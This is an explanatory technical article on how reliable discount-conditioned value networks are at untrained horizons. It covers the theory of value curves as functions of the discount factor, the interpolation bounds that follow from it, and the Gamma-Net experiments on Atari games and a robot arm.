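# Reliability of discount-conditioned value networks at untrained horizons

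## What is a discount-conditioned value network, and what is an untrained horizon?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from rewards. At each discrete time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. Most methods estimate how much reward will follow from a state, and most of these discount later rewards, counting them for less than earlier ones. A discount-conditioned value network is a neural network that takes the discount rate as an input, so one network can make estimates for both short and long timescales. The open question is how reliable these estimates are at rates the network was not trained on, and whether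 anyone can use them to tell when an agent expects reward.

### Value, discount and horizon

The discount factor, written γ, is a number from 0 to below 1. Each step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by γ. The value of a state s is the expected discounted sum of the rewards that follow it under a stated policy:

V(s, γ) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

Here R₁ is the reward on the next step, and the expectation E averages over chance in the environment and in the policy.

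The definition above includes the words "under a stated policy" because the best policy can change with γ. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives an example in which an agent at a fork can go left for an immediate reward of 10, or right for rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. Going right is worth 50γ − 50γ². This is 12.5 at γ = 0.5, so right is better, but only 4.5 at γ = 0.1 and at γ = 0.9, so left is better. "The value at 0.9" is therefore ambiguous unless the policy is stated. The definition holds the policy fixed while γ varies.

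γ can be converted into a number of steps by treating it as the probability that the process continues after each step, with no reward once it stops. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) describes discounting this way. The process then lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, which is the effective horizon, τ.

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon τ (steps) | Weight of a reward delayed by 100 steps |
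|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.90 |

The horizon is an average, so rewards beyond it still count. At γ = 0.99, where the horizon is 100 steps, a reward 300 steps away still carries about 5% of its full weight. The horizon also grows much faster as γ approaches 1. Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a step, while the slightly smaller increase from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 90 steps.

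### One transition, every discount

An agent can learn values by adding up its rewards at the end of a run, but the more common method, temporal-difference learning, corrects the estimates after every step. Suppose the agent moves from state A to state B and receives a reward of 1, and its current estimates at γ = 0.9 are 5 for A and 6 for B. The value of A should equal the reward plus the discounted value of B, so the target for A is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. The temporal-difference error is the target minus the current estimate, 6.4 − 5 = 1.4. With a step size of 0.1, the learner raises its estimate for A by 0.14, to 5.14.

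The target contains the learner's own estimate for B. This is bootstrapping, and it means that a mistake about B passes into A.

The record of the transition (state A, reward 1, state B) contains no discount factor. γ comes in only afterwards, in the arithmetic. The same step therefore yields a target at every other discount too, as long as the learner has an estimate for B at that discount:

| γ | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Target for A | Error |
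|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 6 | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.99 | 40 | 42 | 42.58 | 2.58 |

Sherstan, Dohare and colleagues (2020) based their training method in *Gamma-Nets* on this fact. After each transition, their algorithm picks a set of discounts, computes the error at each one, adds up the gradients and updates the network once. In their experiments on Atari games, the set had eight discounts, always including those for horizons of 1 and 100 steps.

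Training may not use every available target. A discount that the algorithm never picks contributes no error, so the network's output there comes from weights fitted at other discounts. An unvisited entry in a table of values would keep its starting value and look untouched, but a network returns a plausible number whether or not it was trained at that discount.

### Separate heads, a number, or an index

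There are three common ways to get values at many timescales, and only one of them gives a network that accepts a new discount.

The oldest approach is to train a separate estimator, or a separate output of one network, for each discount. Each such estimator or output is called a fixed-discount head. In 2011, Sutton and colleagues provided the general framework with general value functions, which extend the idea of value from reward to any signal. Four functions define a general value function: the policy, the signal to add up, the stopping rule (which covers the discount), and a final value added at the stop. Their system used a separate learner, called a demon, for each general value function.

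Modayil, White and Sutton (2011), in *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot*, scaled this to 2,160 simultaneous predictions on a small mobile robot. They used four discounts, 0, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9875, which at ten steps a second correspond to timescales of roughly 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 8 seconds. As the robot circled its pen past a lamp, the prediction for a light sensor rose before the light reached the sensor and fell before the light faded.

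The design is still in use. Samiei and colleagues keep ten tables of values, nine with horizons that double from 2 steps to 512 and one with no discounting, and train a small network to blend them. *Separating value functions across time-scales* (Romoff and colleagues, 2019) uses a variant in which the heads learn the differences between the values at successive discounts, and adding up the differences recovers the value at each timescale. In all these systems the list of discounts is fixed once training starts. A user who wants a value at a discount between two on the list has to interpolate between the neighbouring heads, and the estimate depends as much on the user's choice of interpolation as on the learner.

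The alternative is to give the network the discount as a numerical input. This idea came from work on goals. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) replaced a collection of demons with one network that takes a state and a description of a goal, and can estimate values for goals it wasn't trained on. They called it an "infinite Horde" of demons.

Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same technique to the discount factor. Their algorithm adjusts γ while the agent learns, so a value function fitted to an earlier γ may be "approximating old returns". They turned γ into a vector of 16 learned numbers and fed it to both the value function and the policy. Across 57 Atari games, the median score, as a percentage of human performance, was 267.9% with this input and 183% without it. An ordinary agent with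 γ fixed at 0.995 reached 211.9%. The input clearly improved play, but game scores are only indirect evidence about the accuracy of the values, because an agent can choose well even when its estimates are all too high by the same amount.

Sherstan and colleagues studied the values themselves and trained at many discounts simultaneously, whereas Xu and colleagues had trained at whatever γ was current. They recommend giving the network both γ and τ as inputs, because γ places long horizons close together (0.99 and 0.999 are nearly the same number) and τ does the same to short ones.

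The remaining design is easy to confuse with this one. Its network also has an extra input that selects a timescale, but the input is an index into a fixed list of discounts. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) used this design for an Atari agent that learns 32 policies with one network. Each policy has its own weight β on an exploration bonus and its own discount, from γ = 0.997 (a horizon of about 333 steps) for the policy that ignores the bonus to γ = 0.99 (100 steps) for the most exploratory one. The network receives the index as a one-hot vector, which has 32 digits and a single 1 marking the chosen entry. Its successor, *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020), keeps the 32 entries and the one-hot input but raises the highest discount to 0.9999, a horizon of 10,000 steps.

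Neither network can produce a value at a new discount, because a one-hot input can represent only the discounts in the training set. For example, the spacing formula in *Never Give Up* puts γ = 0.995, a horizon of 200 steps, between entries 13 (about 201 steps) and 14 (about 194 steps), counting from 0. No one-hot vector represents a point between two entries. Multiplying a one-hot vector by a layer of weights selects one column of those weights, and training fits each column separately. The discount for entry 13, 0.99503, appears in the training targets but never in the input. The network would return something if given half of entry 13 plus half of entry 14, but no training target corresponds to that input. The codes also don't reflect how close the two discounts are, since the codes for entries 13 and 14 are exactly as far apart as those for entries 0 and 31.

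Even at the listed discounts, outputs are hard to compare across entries, because changing the index changes the discount, the weight on the exploration bonus and the policy together. The outputs at entries 5 and 25 are therefore values of different behaviour under different rewards, not just values at different timescales. In *Agent57* the first eight entries are easier to compare, since their bonus weights stay near zero while γ runs from 0.9999 to 0.997, but each entry still has its own policy.

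A network called a universal value function approximator may receive the discount as a number or as an index. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues use the term for their network, which takes a one-hot index, and this is consistent with the 2015 usage. Schaul and colleagues also used one-hot goals in some experiments, to fill in missing pairs of known states and known goals. For entirely new goals, they switched to descriptions in which similar goals have similar features. A numerical γ is a description of this kind, whereas an index only identifies which discount is meant.

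### What "untrained" can mean

The trained range runs from the smallest to the largest discount used in training. A held-out discount is one the experimenter deliberately excludes from training to test the network on it. Querying the network at a held-out discount inside the trained range is interpolation, and querying it at one outside the range is extrapolation. These two categories are still too coarse, because "untrained" covers four situations with different prospects for reliable predictions.

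A network might be trained on discounts drawn at random with horizons between 1 and 20 steps (γ from 0 to 0.95), plus a single horizon of 100 steps (γ = 0.99).

Querying the network at a horizon of 8 steps means setting γ = 0.875. Strictly speaking, this discount is untrained, because the random draws almost certainly never included exactly 0.875. But they included many values very close to it on both sides. An error here would require the output to jump between neighbouring inputs, which rarely happens in networks of ordinary size and training.

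A query at a horizon of 50 steps (γ = 0.98) is also an interpolation, but the nearest trained horizons are 20 and 100. Training constrains the network's predictions at those two horizons, but between them the predictions depend on the architecture and on chance details of the fit. The gap between the two trained horizons is 0.04 when measured in γ and a factor of five when measured in steps.

A horizon of 500 steps (γ = 0.998) lies outside the trained range, and the network has training data only for shorter horizons. The correct value may also be larger than any the network was trained to output. If the agent earns a reward of 1 on every step, the value is exactly τ, so the largest target in training was 100 and the correct output is 500. Sherstan and colleagues limit their claim to timescales "within the training regime".

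The last situation concerns how long ago a discount was trained, rather than how far it is from other trained discounts. Suppose the algorithm trained heavily at γ = 0.9 early on, then moved to longer horizons while the agent's policy kept improving. The targets at 0.9 came from an earlier policy, and later updates at other discounts have since changed the shared weights. Xu and colleagues worried that a changing γ would leave the value function out of date. Giving γ as an input removes the need to refit at each change, but it does not update estimates at discounts that training no longer uses. Detecting this problem requires knowing when training used each discount and under which policy, not just which discounts it used.

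### Why anyone wants such values

Often the designer does not know the useful horizon in advance. Sherstan and colleagues give the example of a car that predicts collisions, where the relevant timescale changes with speed. Samiei and colleagues found that the best horizon varies even in simple grid worlds. It was about 16 steps when an agent gathered tightly clustered rewards, 32 when the rewards were scattered, and 128 in a task with a large, distant, time-limited reward. They also cite recent neuroscience suggesting that different dopamine neurons encode value over different timescales, which gives researchers who study animal learning a reason to care about values at many horizons.

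Values at many discounts can also be weighted and summed to approximate values under other forms of discounting, such as hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight of a reward falls quickly at first and slowly later. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) gives the exact formula, which is an integral over all discounts from 0 to 1. A finite set of heads can't cover all of those discounts, so in practice a sum over a few of them replaces the integral, which introduces some approximation error.

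Then there is timing. A single value mixes up how much reward is coming with how soon, but values at two discounts can pull these apart. Subtract the value at γ = 0.9 from the value at γ = 0.99, and what remains gives almost no weight to immediate rewards, most weight to rewards about 25 steps away, and little to very distant ones. In the simplest case, one reward of unknown size after a fixed delay, the two values determine the delay completely. If they are 3.487 at γ = 0.9 and 9.044 at γ = 0.99, then

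delay = ln(3.487 / 9.044) / ln(0.9 / 0.99) = 10 steps,

and the size of the reward comes out as 10. An estimate of this kind, computed from values at several discounts, is a timing readout. It is the natural way to ask a value-based agent when it expects to be paid, and a network that accepts any γ seems to offer as many readings as one likes.

However, the formula gives a delay for any two positive numbers. If one of the values is wrong because of the network's architecture, its training or a poor fit, the delay is wrong too. The ten steps are then an approximation artifact, meaning a feature of the network's output that is absent from the true values.

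## How does the true value of a state change with the discount?

To recognise an artifact, one has to know what the true values look like. For a given state and a fixed policy, plotting V(s, γ) against γ gives a curve, which a perfect discount-conditioned network would reproduce for every state. The mathematical properties of these curves determine how much the values at some discounts constrain the values at others.

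### A sum over delays

Write c₀ for the expected next reward, c₁ for the expected reward one step later, and so on. The definition of value then becomes

V(s, γ) = c₀ + c₁γ + c₂γ² + c₃γ³ + …

The true value of a state is a power series in γ whose coefficients are the expected rewards at each delay. These coefficients depend on the state, the environment and the policy, but not on γ, so changing the discount only changes the weight on each expected reward.

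Two simple cases recur below. If the only reward is a 1 delayed by 20 steps, the value is γ²⁰, which stays near zero for most of the range of γ and climbs to 1 at the end. If the agent earns 1 on every step, the value is the effective horizon, τ = 1/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

### A ratio of polynomials

When the environment has a finite number of states, n, the infinite series collapses into a finite formula. Let r be the column of expected next rewards, one entry per state. Let P be the table of transition probabilities under the policy, so that the entry in row i and column j is the chance of moving from state i to state j in one step. For all states together, the rule that a value equals the next reward plus the discounted next value reads V = r + γPV, and solving for V gives

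V = (I − γP)⁻¹r

where I is the identity matrix. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, use Cramer's rule, a textbook formula for solving linear equations, to show that each state's value is a rational function of γ, meaning one polynomial divided by another.

Suppose a working machine gives a reward of 1 per step and survives each step with probability 0.9. Once it fails, the reward is 0. The value of a working machine satisfies V = 1 + 0.9γV, so V = 1/(1 − 0.9γ). This is 5.26 at γ = 0.9 and 9.17 at γ = 0.99, and it approaches 10 as γ approaches 1.

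The numerator has degree at most n − 1 and the denominator at most n, so exact values at 2n different discounts would determine the whole curve. This is little help in practice, because an Atari game has far too many states and a network's values are never exact.

The rational form also doesn't restrict the curve much when n is unknown. *The Value Functions of Markov Decision Processes* (Lehrer, Solan and Solan, 2015) shows exactly which functions can occur in a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent acting in an environment, with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. For a fixed policy, the denominator's roots must either lie outside the unit circle in the complex plane or be roots of unity, with none of the roots of unity repeated, so the curve stays finite for γ below 1. The paper also proves the converse, that every rational function meeting this condition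 is the value curve of some process.

Every polynomial meets the condition, so without some limit on the size or sign of the rewards, correct values at any finite set of trained discounts do not constrain the value at any other discount. For example, three successive rewards of 855, −1,850 and 1,000 have a value of 0 at γ = 0.90 and γ = 0.95, but −0.625 at γ = 0.925. Adding these rewards to any other stream leaves its values at 0.90 and 0.95 unchanged but lowers its value at 0.925 by 0.625. Multiplying the three rewards by a million makes that change a million times as large.

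### From one discount to another

If the values of all states are known at one discount, β, and the transition probabilities are known too, the values at any other discount γ follow. The two sets of values satisfy

V_γ = r + γPV_γ and V_β = r + βPV_β.

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes r:

V_γ − V_β = γPV_γ − βPV_β.

Adding and subtracting γPV_β on the right-hand side gives

V_γ − V_β = γP(V_γ − V_β) + (γ − β)PV_β,

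and collecting the difference on the left yields the identity

V_γ − V_β = (γ − β)(I − γP)⁻¹PV_β.

The right-hand side has the same form as a value at discount γ, with (γ − β)PV_β in place of the reward. The difference between the values at the two horizons is therefore itself a value, where the reward on each step is a small multiple of the shorter-horizon value of the next state. The difference-learning heads in *Separating value functions across time-scales* train on exactly this relation. *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* (Tang, Rowland and colleagues, 2021) applies the identity repeatedly to estimate values at longer horizons.

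We can check the identity using the reward after 20 steps. With β = 0.90 and γ = 0.95, the sum of 0.05 × 0.95ʲ × 0.90¹⁹⁻ʲ for j from 0 to 19 is 0.237, which matches 0.95²⁰ − 0.90²⁰.

The identity requires V_β at every state the agent may reach, because a state's value at one discount does not determine its value at another. For example, a state with a reward of 1 after 20 steps and a state with an immediate reward of 0.122 have the same value at γ = 0.90. At γ = 0.95, the first is worth 0.358 and the second is still worth 0.122. A network can distinguish these states at the longer horizon only from their other features or from training at that horizon.

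### Slope and curvature

Limits on the rewards do constrain the curve. Suppose no expected reward exceeds R in size. Differentiating the power series gives a slope of c₁ + 2c₂γ + 3c₃γ² + …, which is at most

R(1 + 2γ + 3γ² + …) = R/(1 − γ)² = Rτ².

Differentiating again gives a second derivative of at most 2R/(1 − γ)³. *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Feinberg and He, 2026) proves a general result that includes both bounds. Each further derivative can bring in another factor of 1/(1 − γ). A constant reward of R at every step reaches the bounds exactly, so tightening them requires knowing more about the environment.

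The second derivative controls how badly a straight line can miss the curve. A line drawn between two points a distance h apart misses a smooth curve by at most h²/8 times the largest second derivative in between. Here the bound on that derivative is largest at the upper end, γ_hi, so the error is at most

h²R / (4(1 − γ_hi)³).

Because the denominator is cubed, gaps of equal width in γ are much harder to interpolate across near γ = 1. Each gap below is 0.05 wide, and R = 1.

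| Gap in γ | Gap in horizon (steps) | Largest possible error | Error at the midpoint for a reward of 1 on every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.55 | 2 to 2.2 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 5 to 6.7 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 10 to 20 | 5 | 1.7 |
| 0.94 to 0.99 | 16.7 to 100 | 625 | 30 |

The bound in the last row is useless, since no value at these discounts can exceed 100. It is pessimistic because it assumes the curve bends everywhere as sharply as it could at the upper end. But the actual error in that row is also large, since the line gives 58 where the true value is 29.

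Spacing the discounts by horizon works better. If each horizon is twice the previous one, the bound is always a quarter of the largest possible value at the longer horizon, whether the two horizons are 10 and 20 steps or 1,000 and 2,000. This partly justifies doubling the horizon from one head to the next, as Samiei and colleagues do and as *Separating value functions across time-scales* does by default.

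Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann (2025) point out in *Revisiting Value Iteration* that the matrix formula breaks down at γ = 1 because I − P has no inverse. The gain and the bias replace the value there. The gain is the long-run average reward per step, and the bias is the total amount by which the rewards from a given state exceed or fall short of that average. At long horizons, the value is close to gain × τ + bias. For example, if an agent waits 20 steps and then earns 1 per step, the gain is 1 and the bias is −20. At τ = 1,000, the approximation gives 980, and the true value is 980.2.

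Multiplying the value by 1 − γ removes the growth. Hordijk showed that in a finite problem the slope of this rescaled value stays bounded near γ = 1, but the bound depends on the problem and can be large when the environment is slow to settle. If the wait is 1,000 steps instead of 20, the rescaled value is γ¹⁰⁰⁰, which rises from 0.00004 at γ = 0.99 to 0.37 at γ = 0.999. A network that outputs rescaled values still has to learn where that rise occurs.

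As the discount changes, the differences between state values can stay much steadier than their overall level. Feinberg and He bound the spread, the highest state value minus the lowest, using the Dobrushin coefficient. This coefficient is 1 minus the smallest overlap between any two states' next-state probabilities. When it is 0.5, the spread changes by at most 10% of its size between γ = 0.90 and γ = 0.999, while the overall level can grow a hundredfold. In such an environment, a network could rank the states correctly at an untrained horizon and still get all their values badly wrong. The bound does not guarantee a steady spread when the coefficient is 1, as in any deterministic environment where two states lead to different successors.

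### One reward after 20 steps

A small example shows how much the method of interpolation matters. The only reward is 1, received after 20 steps, and the values at γ = 0.90 and γ = 0.95 are known exactly, at 0.122 and 0.358. The task is to estimate the value at γ = 0.925, which is truly 0.925²⁰ = 0.210.

γ = 0.925 lies halfway between the two known points, so linear interpolation in γ gives the average of their values, 0.240, which is 14% too high. In τ, the known points are at 10 and 20 steps and the query is at 13.3, only a third of the way along, so linear interpolation gives 0.122 + 0.237/3 = 0.201, about 5% too low. Interpolating the logarithm of the value linearly in log γ is exact here, because log γ²⁰ = 20 log γ.

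The ranking changes when the reward is 1 on every step. The value then equals τ, so interpolating in τ is exact, unlike the logarithmic method.

| Method | One reward after 20 steps (truth 0.210) | A reward of 1 on every step (truth 13.33) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line in γ | 0.240 | 15.00 |
| Straight line in τ | 0.201 | 13.33 |
| Straight line in log V against log γ | 0.210 | 14.21 |

The best interpolation method depends on when the rewards arrive, which is what a timing readout is meant to measure. A neural network also interpolates, in a way that depends on its architecture and how it receives γ. All the errors in the table occur even with exact values at both ends, so none of them come from training error.

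### What non-negative rewards rule out

In many environments, rewards are never negative, so the coefficients c₀, c₁, c₂, … are all zero or positive. This considerably restricts the shape of the curve.

The value and all its derivatives with respect to γ are non-negative, because differentiating a power series with non-negative coefficients gives another such series. Since the first derivative is non-negative, the value never falls as the horizon grows. Since the second is non-negative, the curve is convex, so it never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. Feinberg and He's matrix formula for the derivatives gives the same result. At γ = 0, every term but the first disappears, and the value is the expected next reward. This case is easy to check because its training target contains no bootstrapping.

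A stronger constraint appears on logarithmic axes. The slope of log V against log γ is

(c₁γ + 2c₂γ² + 3c₃γ³ + …) / (c₀ + c₁γ + c₂γ² + …)

The slope of log V with respect to log γ is the average delay of the rewards, with each reward weighted by its contribution to the value. This is why values can reveal when rewards arrive. Raising γ shifts weight towards later rewards, so the average delay never decreases. Log V is therefore convex in log γ.

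Convexity on logarithmic axes rules out the first estimate in the 20-step example, which was 0.240 at γ = 0.925. A stream of non-negative rewards worth 0.122 at γ = 0.90 and 0.358 at γ = 0.95 can be worth at most 0.210 at γ = 0.925. Ordinary convexity permits the estimate because it comes from linear interpolation between the two exact values.

The constraints bound the value much less tightly from below than from above. Two reward streams can match in value at both γ = 0.90 and γ = 0.95 but be worth 0.210 and 0.123 at γ = 0.925. The second stream is an immediate reward of 0.122 followed by a reward of about 6,760 after 200 steps. Both streams satisfy every constraint, so a network that returned either value at γ = 0.925 would pass. Ruling out the lower value requires outside knowledge, such as a cap on the size of rewards.

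If some rewards are negative, the curve can rise and fall, and none of these constraints apply directly. But if the rewards have a known lower bound −m, adding m to every reward makes them all non-negative and raises the value by exactly mτ. The corrected curve V + mτ must then satisfy all the constraints, though a large m makes the test less sensitive.

### When the best policy depends on the discount

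So far the policy has been the same at every discount. Many algorithms instead estimate the value of the best policy for each discount.

At the fork described by Samiei and colleagues, going left is worth 10 and going right is worth 50γ − 50γ², so the two are equal at γ ≈ 0.276 and γ ≈ 0.724. The value of the best choice is 10 up to γ ≈ 0.276, rises to 12.5 at γ = 0.5, falls back to 10 at γ ≈ 0.724 and stays there. The curve is continuous at γ ≈ 0.276, but its slope jumps from 0 to about 22.

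Linear interpolation between discounts is less accurate across a kink. Between γ = 0.45 and γ = 0.55, where the fork's curve is smooth, a straight line is off by 0.125 at the midpoint, and halving the gap cuts the error to a quarter, 0.031. When a gap of the same width is centred on the first kink, the error is 0.50, and halving the gap only reduces it to 0.26. The error bound based on curvature does not apply here because the second derivative does not exist at a kink.

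*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls such switches optimal policy shifts. Its analysis suggests that in the vast majority of deterministic environments, some reward function makes the best action depend on γ. Grand-Clément and Petrik construct a problem with six states and two policies in which the best policy alternates at γ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Given enough states, the same method can produce any even number of switches at any chosen discounts.

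Two policies can tie at a discount without producing a kink in the value curve. In another of their examples, one action gives a reward of 1 immediately and a second leads to later rewards worth (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². This second value reaches 1 at γ = 0.75 and is lower everywhere else. Both actions are therefore optimal at γ = 0.75, but the optimal value is 1 at every discount. An agent's behaviour can change at a discount where the value curve has no kink.

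A given finite problem has a finite number of kinks. The difference between two policies' values is also a rational function, and with n states its numerator has degree at most 2n − 1, so the two curves meet at no more than 2n − 1 discounts unless they are identical. There is therefore a last switch, above which the set of best policies stays the same. A policy that is best for every discount sufficiently close to 1 is called Blackwell-optimal, after David Blackwell, who proved in 1962 that every finite problem has one.

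The last switch can occur at a discount extremely close to 1. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) reviews constructions with random transitions in which it occurs at an effective horizon on the order of 2^(n/3) steps, where n is the number of states. For 60 states, 2^(n/3) is about a million. A curve that is smooth over the whole trained range may therefore still have kinks beyond it.

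Some of the earlier results still hold when the policy changes. Feinberg and He show that the best value remains continuous and has the same kind of limit on how fast it can change. With non-negative rewards it also remains convex, on both ordinary and logarithmic axes, because the maximum of convex curves is convex.

The value of an agent's behaviour changes continuously with γ only if the agent switches policies exactly where the two tie. A learned policy that takes γ as an input, like the one Xu and colleagues trained, may switch too early or too late. If an agent at the fork starts going right only at γ = 0.4, the value of its behaviour jumps there from 10 to 12. A network whose output jumps suddenly may therefore be accurately estimating the value of an imperfect policy.

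## How accurate are these networks inside the range they were trained on?

An estimate between two discounts can be off even when the values at both are exact, and a trained network's values are only approximate. Most of the direct evidence about its errors comes from Sherstan and colleagues. They trained discount-conditioned networks, which they call Γ-nets, on discounts spread densely over horizons from 1 to 100 steps. On Atari games, a Γ-net was slightly less accurate than separate networks trained for one discount each. It was also less accurate than a simpler method, which takes a weighted average of the outputs of the two fixed-discount networks nearest to the wanted horizon.

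### Which discounts to train on

After each transition, the training algorithm computes errors at a list of discounts. Drawing γ uniformly at random would put almost all of the training on short horizons, while drawing τ uniformly would put almost all of it on long ones.

| Horizon (steps) | Share of draws with γ uniform from 0 to 0.99 | Share of draws with τ uniform from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
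| 1 to 2 | 51% | 1% |
| 2 to 10 | 40% | 8% |
| 10 to 50 | 8% | 40% |
| 50 to 100 | 1% | 51% |

In their standard Atari set-up, Sherstan and colleagues draw three discounts from each scale and always add the two ends of the range, so any query inside the range lies between the smallest and largest discounts the network was trained on. At the end of an episode there is no next state to bootstrap from, so the target at every discount is the final reward.

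Errors at long horizons also tend to be larger, so they can dominate training. Suppose an agent earns 1 on every step, so the correct value is 100 at a horizon of 100 steps and 1 at a horizon of 1 step. If the estimate for the current state is 10% too high and the estimate for the next state is right, the temporal-difference error is −10 at the long horizon and −0.1 at the short one. Because training minimises squared error, the error at the long horizon counts 10,000 times as much.

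Multiplying each error by 1 − γ remedies this, making both errors in this example −0.1. In effect, the network then learns the rescaled value (1 − γ)V, and dividing its output by 1 − γ recovers V. This balances the horizons well if values grow in proportion to τ, as they do when an agent receives a steady reward. With other rewards, it can shrink the long-horizon errors too much.

### A square wave and a robot arm

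The first test is to predict the discounted sum of a square wave that alternates between 1 and −1 in a cycle of 100 steps, with no decisions involved. The estimator is linear and uses tile coding, which covers the inputs, including the discount, with many overlapping grids and activates one feature per grid. Nearby discounts share most of their features, so training at one also changes the estimate at the other. Each configuration ran 100 times for 50,000 steps, training at six discounts per step, and the reported errors are averages over the last 5,000 steps.

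The plotted predictions follow the true return closely at all horizons. Loss scaling (multiplication by 1 − γ) improved predictions at short horizons but worsened them at long ones, probably because it gives long-horizon errors too little weight. The wave averages zero, so its values do not grow in proportion to the horizon. At a horizon of 100 steps, the highest value is only about 25, which scaling reduces to 0.25, while at a horizon of 1 step the highest value stays at 1.

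In the second test, a person used a joystick to steer the shoulder and elbow of a robot arm, sliding a rod around the inside of a wire maze. The recording covers about 50 circuits in 12 minutes, at 30 readings a second. The Γ-net received both joint positions along with γ and τ, and predicted the shoulder's speed. It trained at 32 discounts per step, 29 of them drawn from the τ scale, because at 30 readings a second the horizons that matter are probably longer than 10 steps. The baselines were fixed-discount predictors that used the same settings.

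| γ | Horizon | Γ-net, total absolute error | Fixed-discount predictor | Γ-net relative to fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.33 s | 1025 | 1124 | −9% |
| 0.9666 | 1 s | 602 | 822 | −27% |
| 0.98333 | 2 s | 379 | 440 | −14% |
| 0.99 | 3.3 s | 273 | 253 | +8% |

The Γ-net did better at three of the four discounts and worse at 0.99. Because 0.99 is an end of the range, the Γ-net trained on it at every step, so a lack of training at that discount can't explain the worse result.

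The Γ-net's three wins are weaker evidence than they look. At each step it made 32 corrections to its weights, while the fixed-discount predictor made one. Both used the same step size, which shrank to zero over roughly 21,600 steps, so the fixed-discount predictors may have had too little training. The errors also come from the recording that both were trained on, so they do not measure performance on new movements. They compare each prediction with the return that actually followed, and because a person's hand never moves the same way twice, even a perfect predictor would have some error.

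The error totals fall as the horizon grows, although unscaled errors would normally rise. They may be errors in the rescaled values, since the accompanying plots show rescaled predictions. Rescaling would not affect comparisons within a row, but 273 at the longest horizon would not necessarily be a better result than 1025 at the shortest.

### Measuring accuracy on Atari

The Atari experiments provide a better reference, because a simulator can be run forward many times from the same state. Sherstan and colleagues took agents already trained with Rainbow, a standard deep reinforcement learning method, and kept their policies fixed. The Γ-net had five layers and took as input the discount and 512 numbers from the last shared layer of the agent's frozen network.

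The main results are for Centipede. The Γ-net trained on 20 million frames of play by an agent that had itself trained for 25 million frames. To estimate the correct values, the experimenters let the agent play and saved the full game state every 30 steps, starting at a random point early in each episode. From each of the 269 saved states, they ran the game to its end 1,000 times and averaged the discounted rewards. The runs differ mainly because the simulator ignores the agent's chosen action 25% of the time and may repeat the previous one.

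An average over 1,000 runs has a sampling error of about 3% of the spread between single runs, so these Monte Carlo returns are a reliable reference. The experimenters compared these returns with the network's output at horizons of 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 steps. They also trained a separate fixed-discount network for each of the nine horizons, using the same architecture without the discount input. Every result is an average over six random seeds and the last 5 million frames of training.

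A second set of experiments used agents trained for 200 million frames on five games: Asteroids, Atlantis, Centipede, ChopperCommand and Qbert. These experiments cover only horizons of 1, 10, 20, 40 and 100 steps.

### A low error from a constant output

While tuning the networks, Sherstan and colleagues noticed that a configuration could have the lowest squared error even when its network had learned to output the same number, close to the average return, for every state of the game.

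Squared error can penalise a network that ranks states correctly but overestimates them all more than one that can't tell them apart. Suppose five states have true values of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. A network that always outputs 10 has a mean squared error of 2. A network that outputs 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 gets the ranking and every difference between states right, but each value is 2 too high. Its mean squared error is 4, so choosing by squared error alone would favour the constant network.

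The best constant prediction has an error equal to the variance of the true values across states. The less the states differ, the harder it is for a state-dependent prediction to beat it. This is a particular problem at long horizons when an agent earns reward at a steady rate, because the average value then grows with τ while the differences between states may hardly change.

The experimenters therefore checked the correlation between predictions and Monte Carlo returns across the evaluation points, and dropped any configuration whose correlation was not positive. This is a weak test, since a correlation of 0.05 would pass. They also plotted the correlation at each horizon, which is more informative. Correlation is not enough on its own either, because it ignores level and scale. Doubling all the outputs of the second network above would leave its correlation at a perfect 1 but make its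 values badly wrong, so a network has to do well on both measures.

The failure matters a great deal for timing because a network could ignore the state and still respond to γ, since average returns differ between horizons. If its constant outputs were 3.487 at γ = 0.9 and 9.044 at γ = 0.99, the formula for a single delayed reward would give a delay of 10 steps in every state, even one step before the reward arrives. The estimated delay could look reasonable on average while containing no information about the agent's current state.

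Networks with a fixed discount can also produce constant outputs. Sherstan (2020) gives an example in *Representation and General Value Functions*, the doctoral thesis that includes a longer account of the Γ-net study. An agent in a 3D video game predicted the discounted future value of every pixel on its screen at γ = 0.9. The prediction follows the true return very well for one of the two pixels plotted, but it is a flat line for the other.

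### How small is the "small cost"?

Sherstan and colleagues conclude that Γ-nets can predict arbitrary timescales "with only a small cost in accuracy" compared with fixed-discount networks. The size of that loss is hard to determine from their plots. Squared errors are so much larger at 100 steps than at 1 step that a single plot could not show both, so at each horizon the researchers divide every error by the largest mean error in the plot. Mean squared errors of 0.5 and 0.4 at one horizon would appear as 1.0 and 0.8, and so would errors of 5,000 and 4,000 at another. The plots therefore show which network did better at a given horizon, but not whether either was off by 2% or by 50%, and results from different plots can't be compared.

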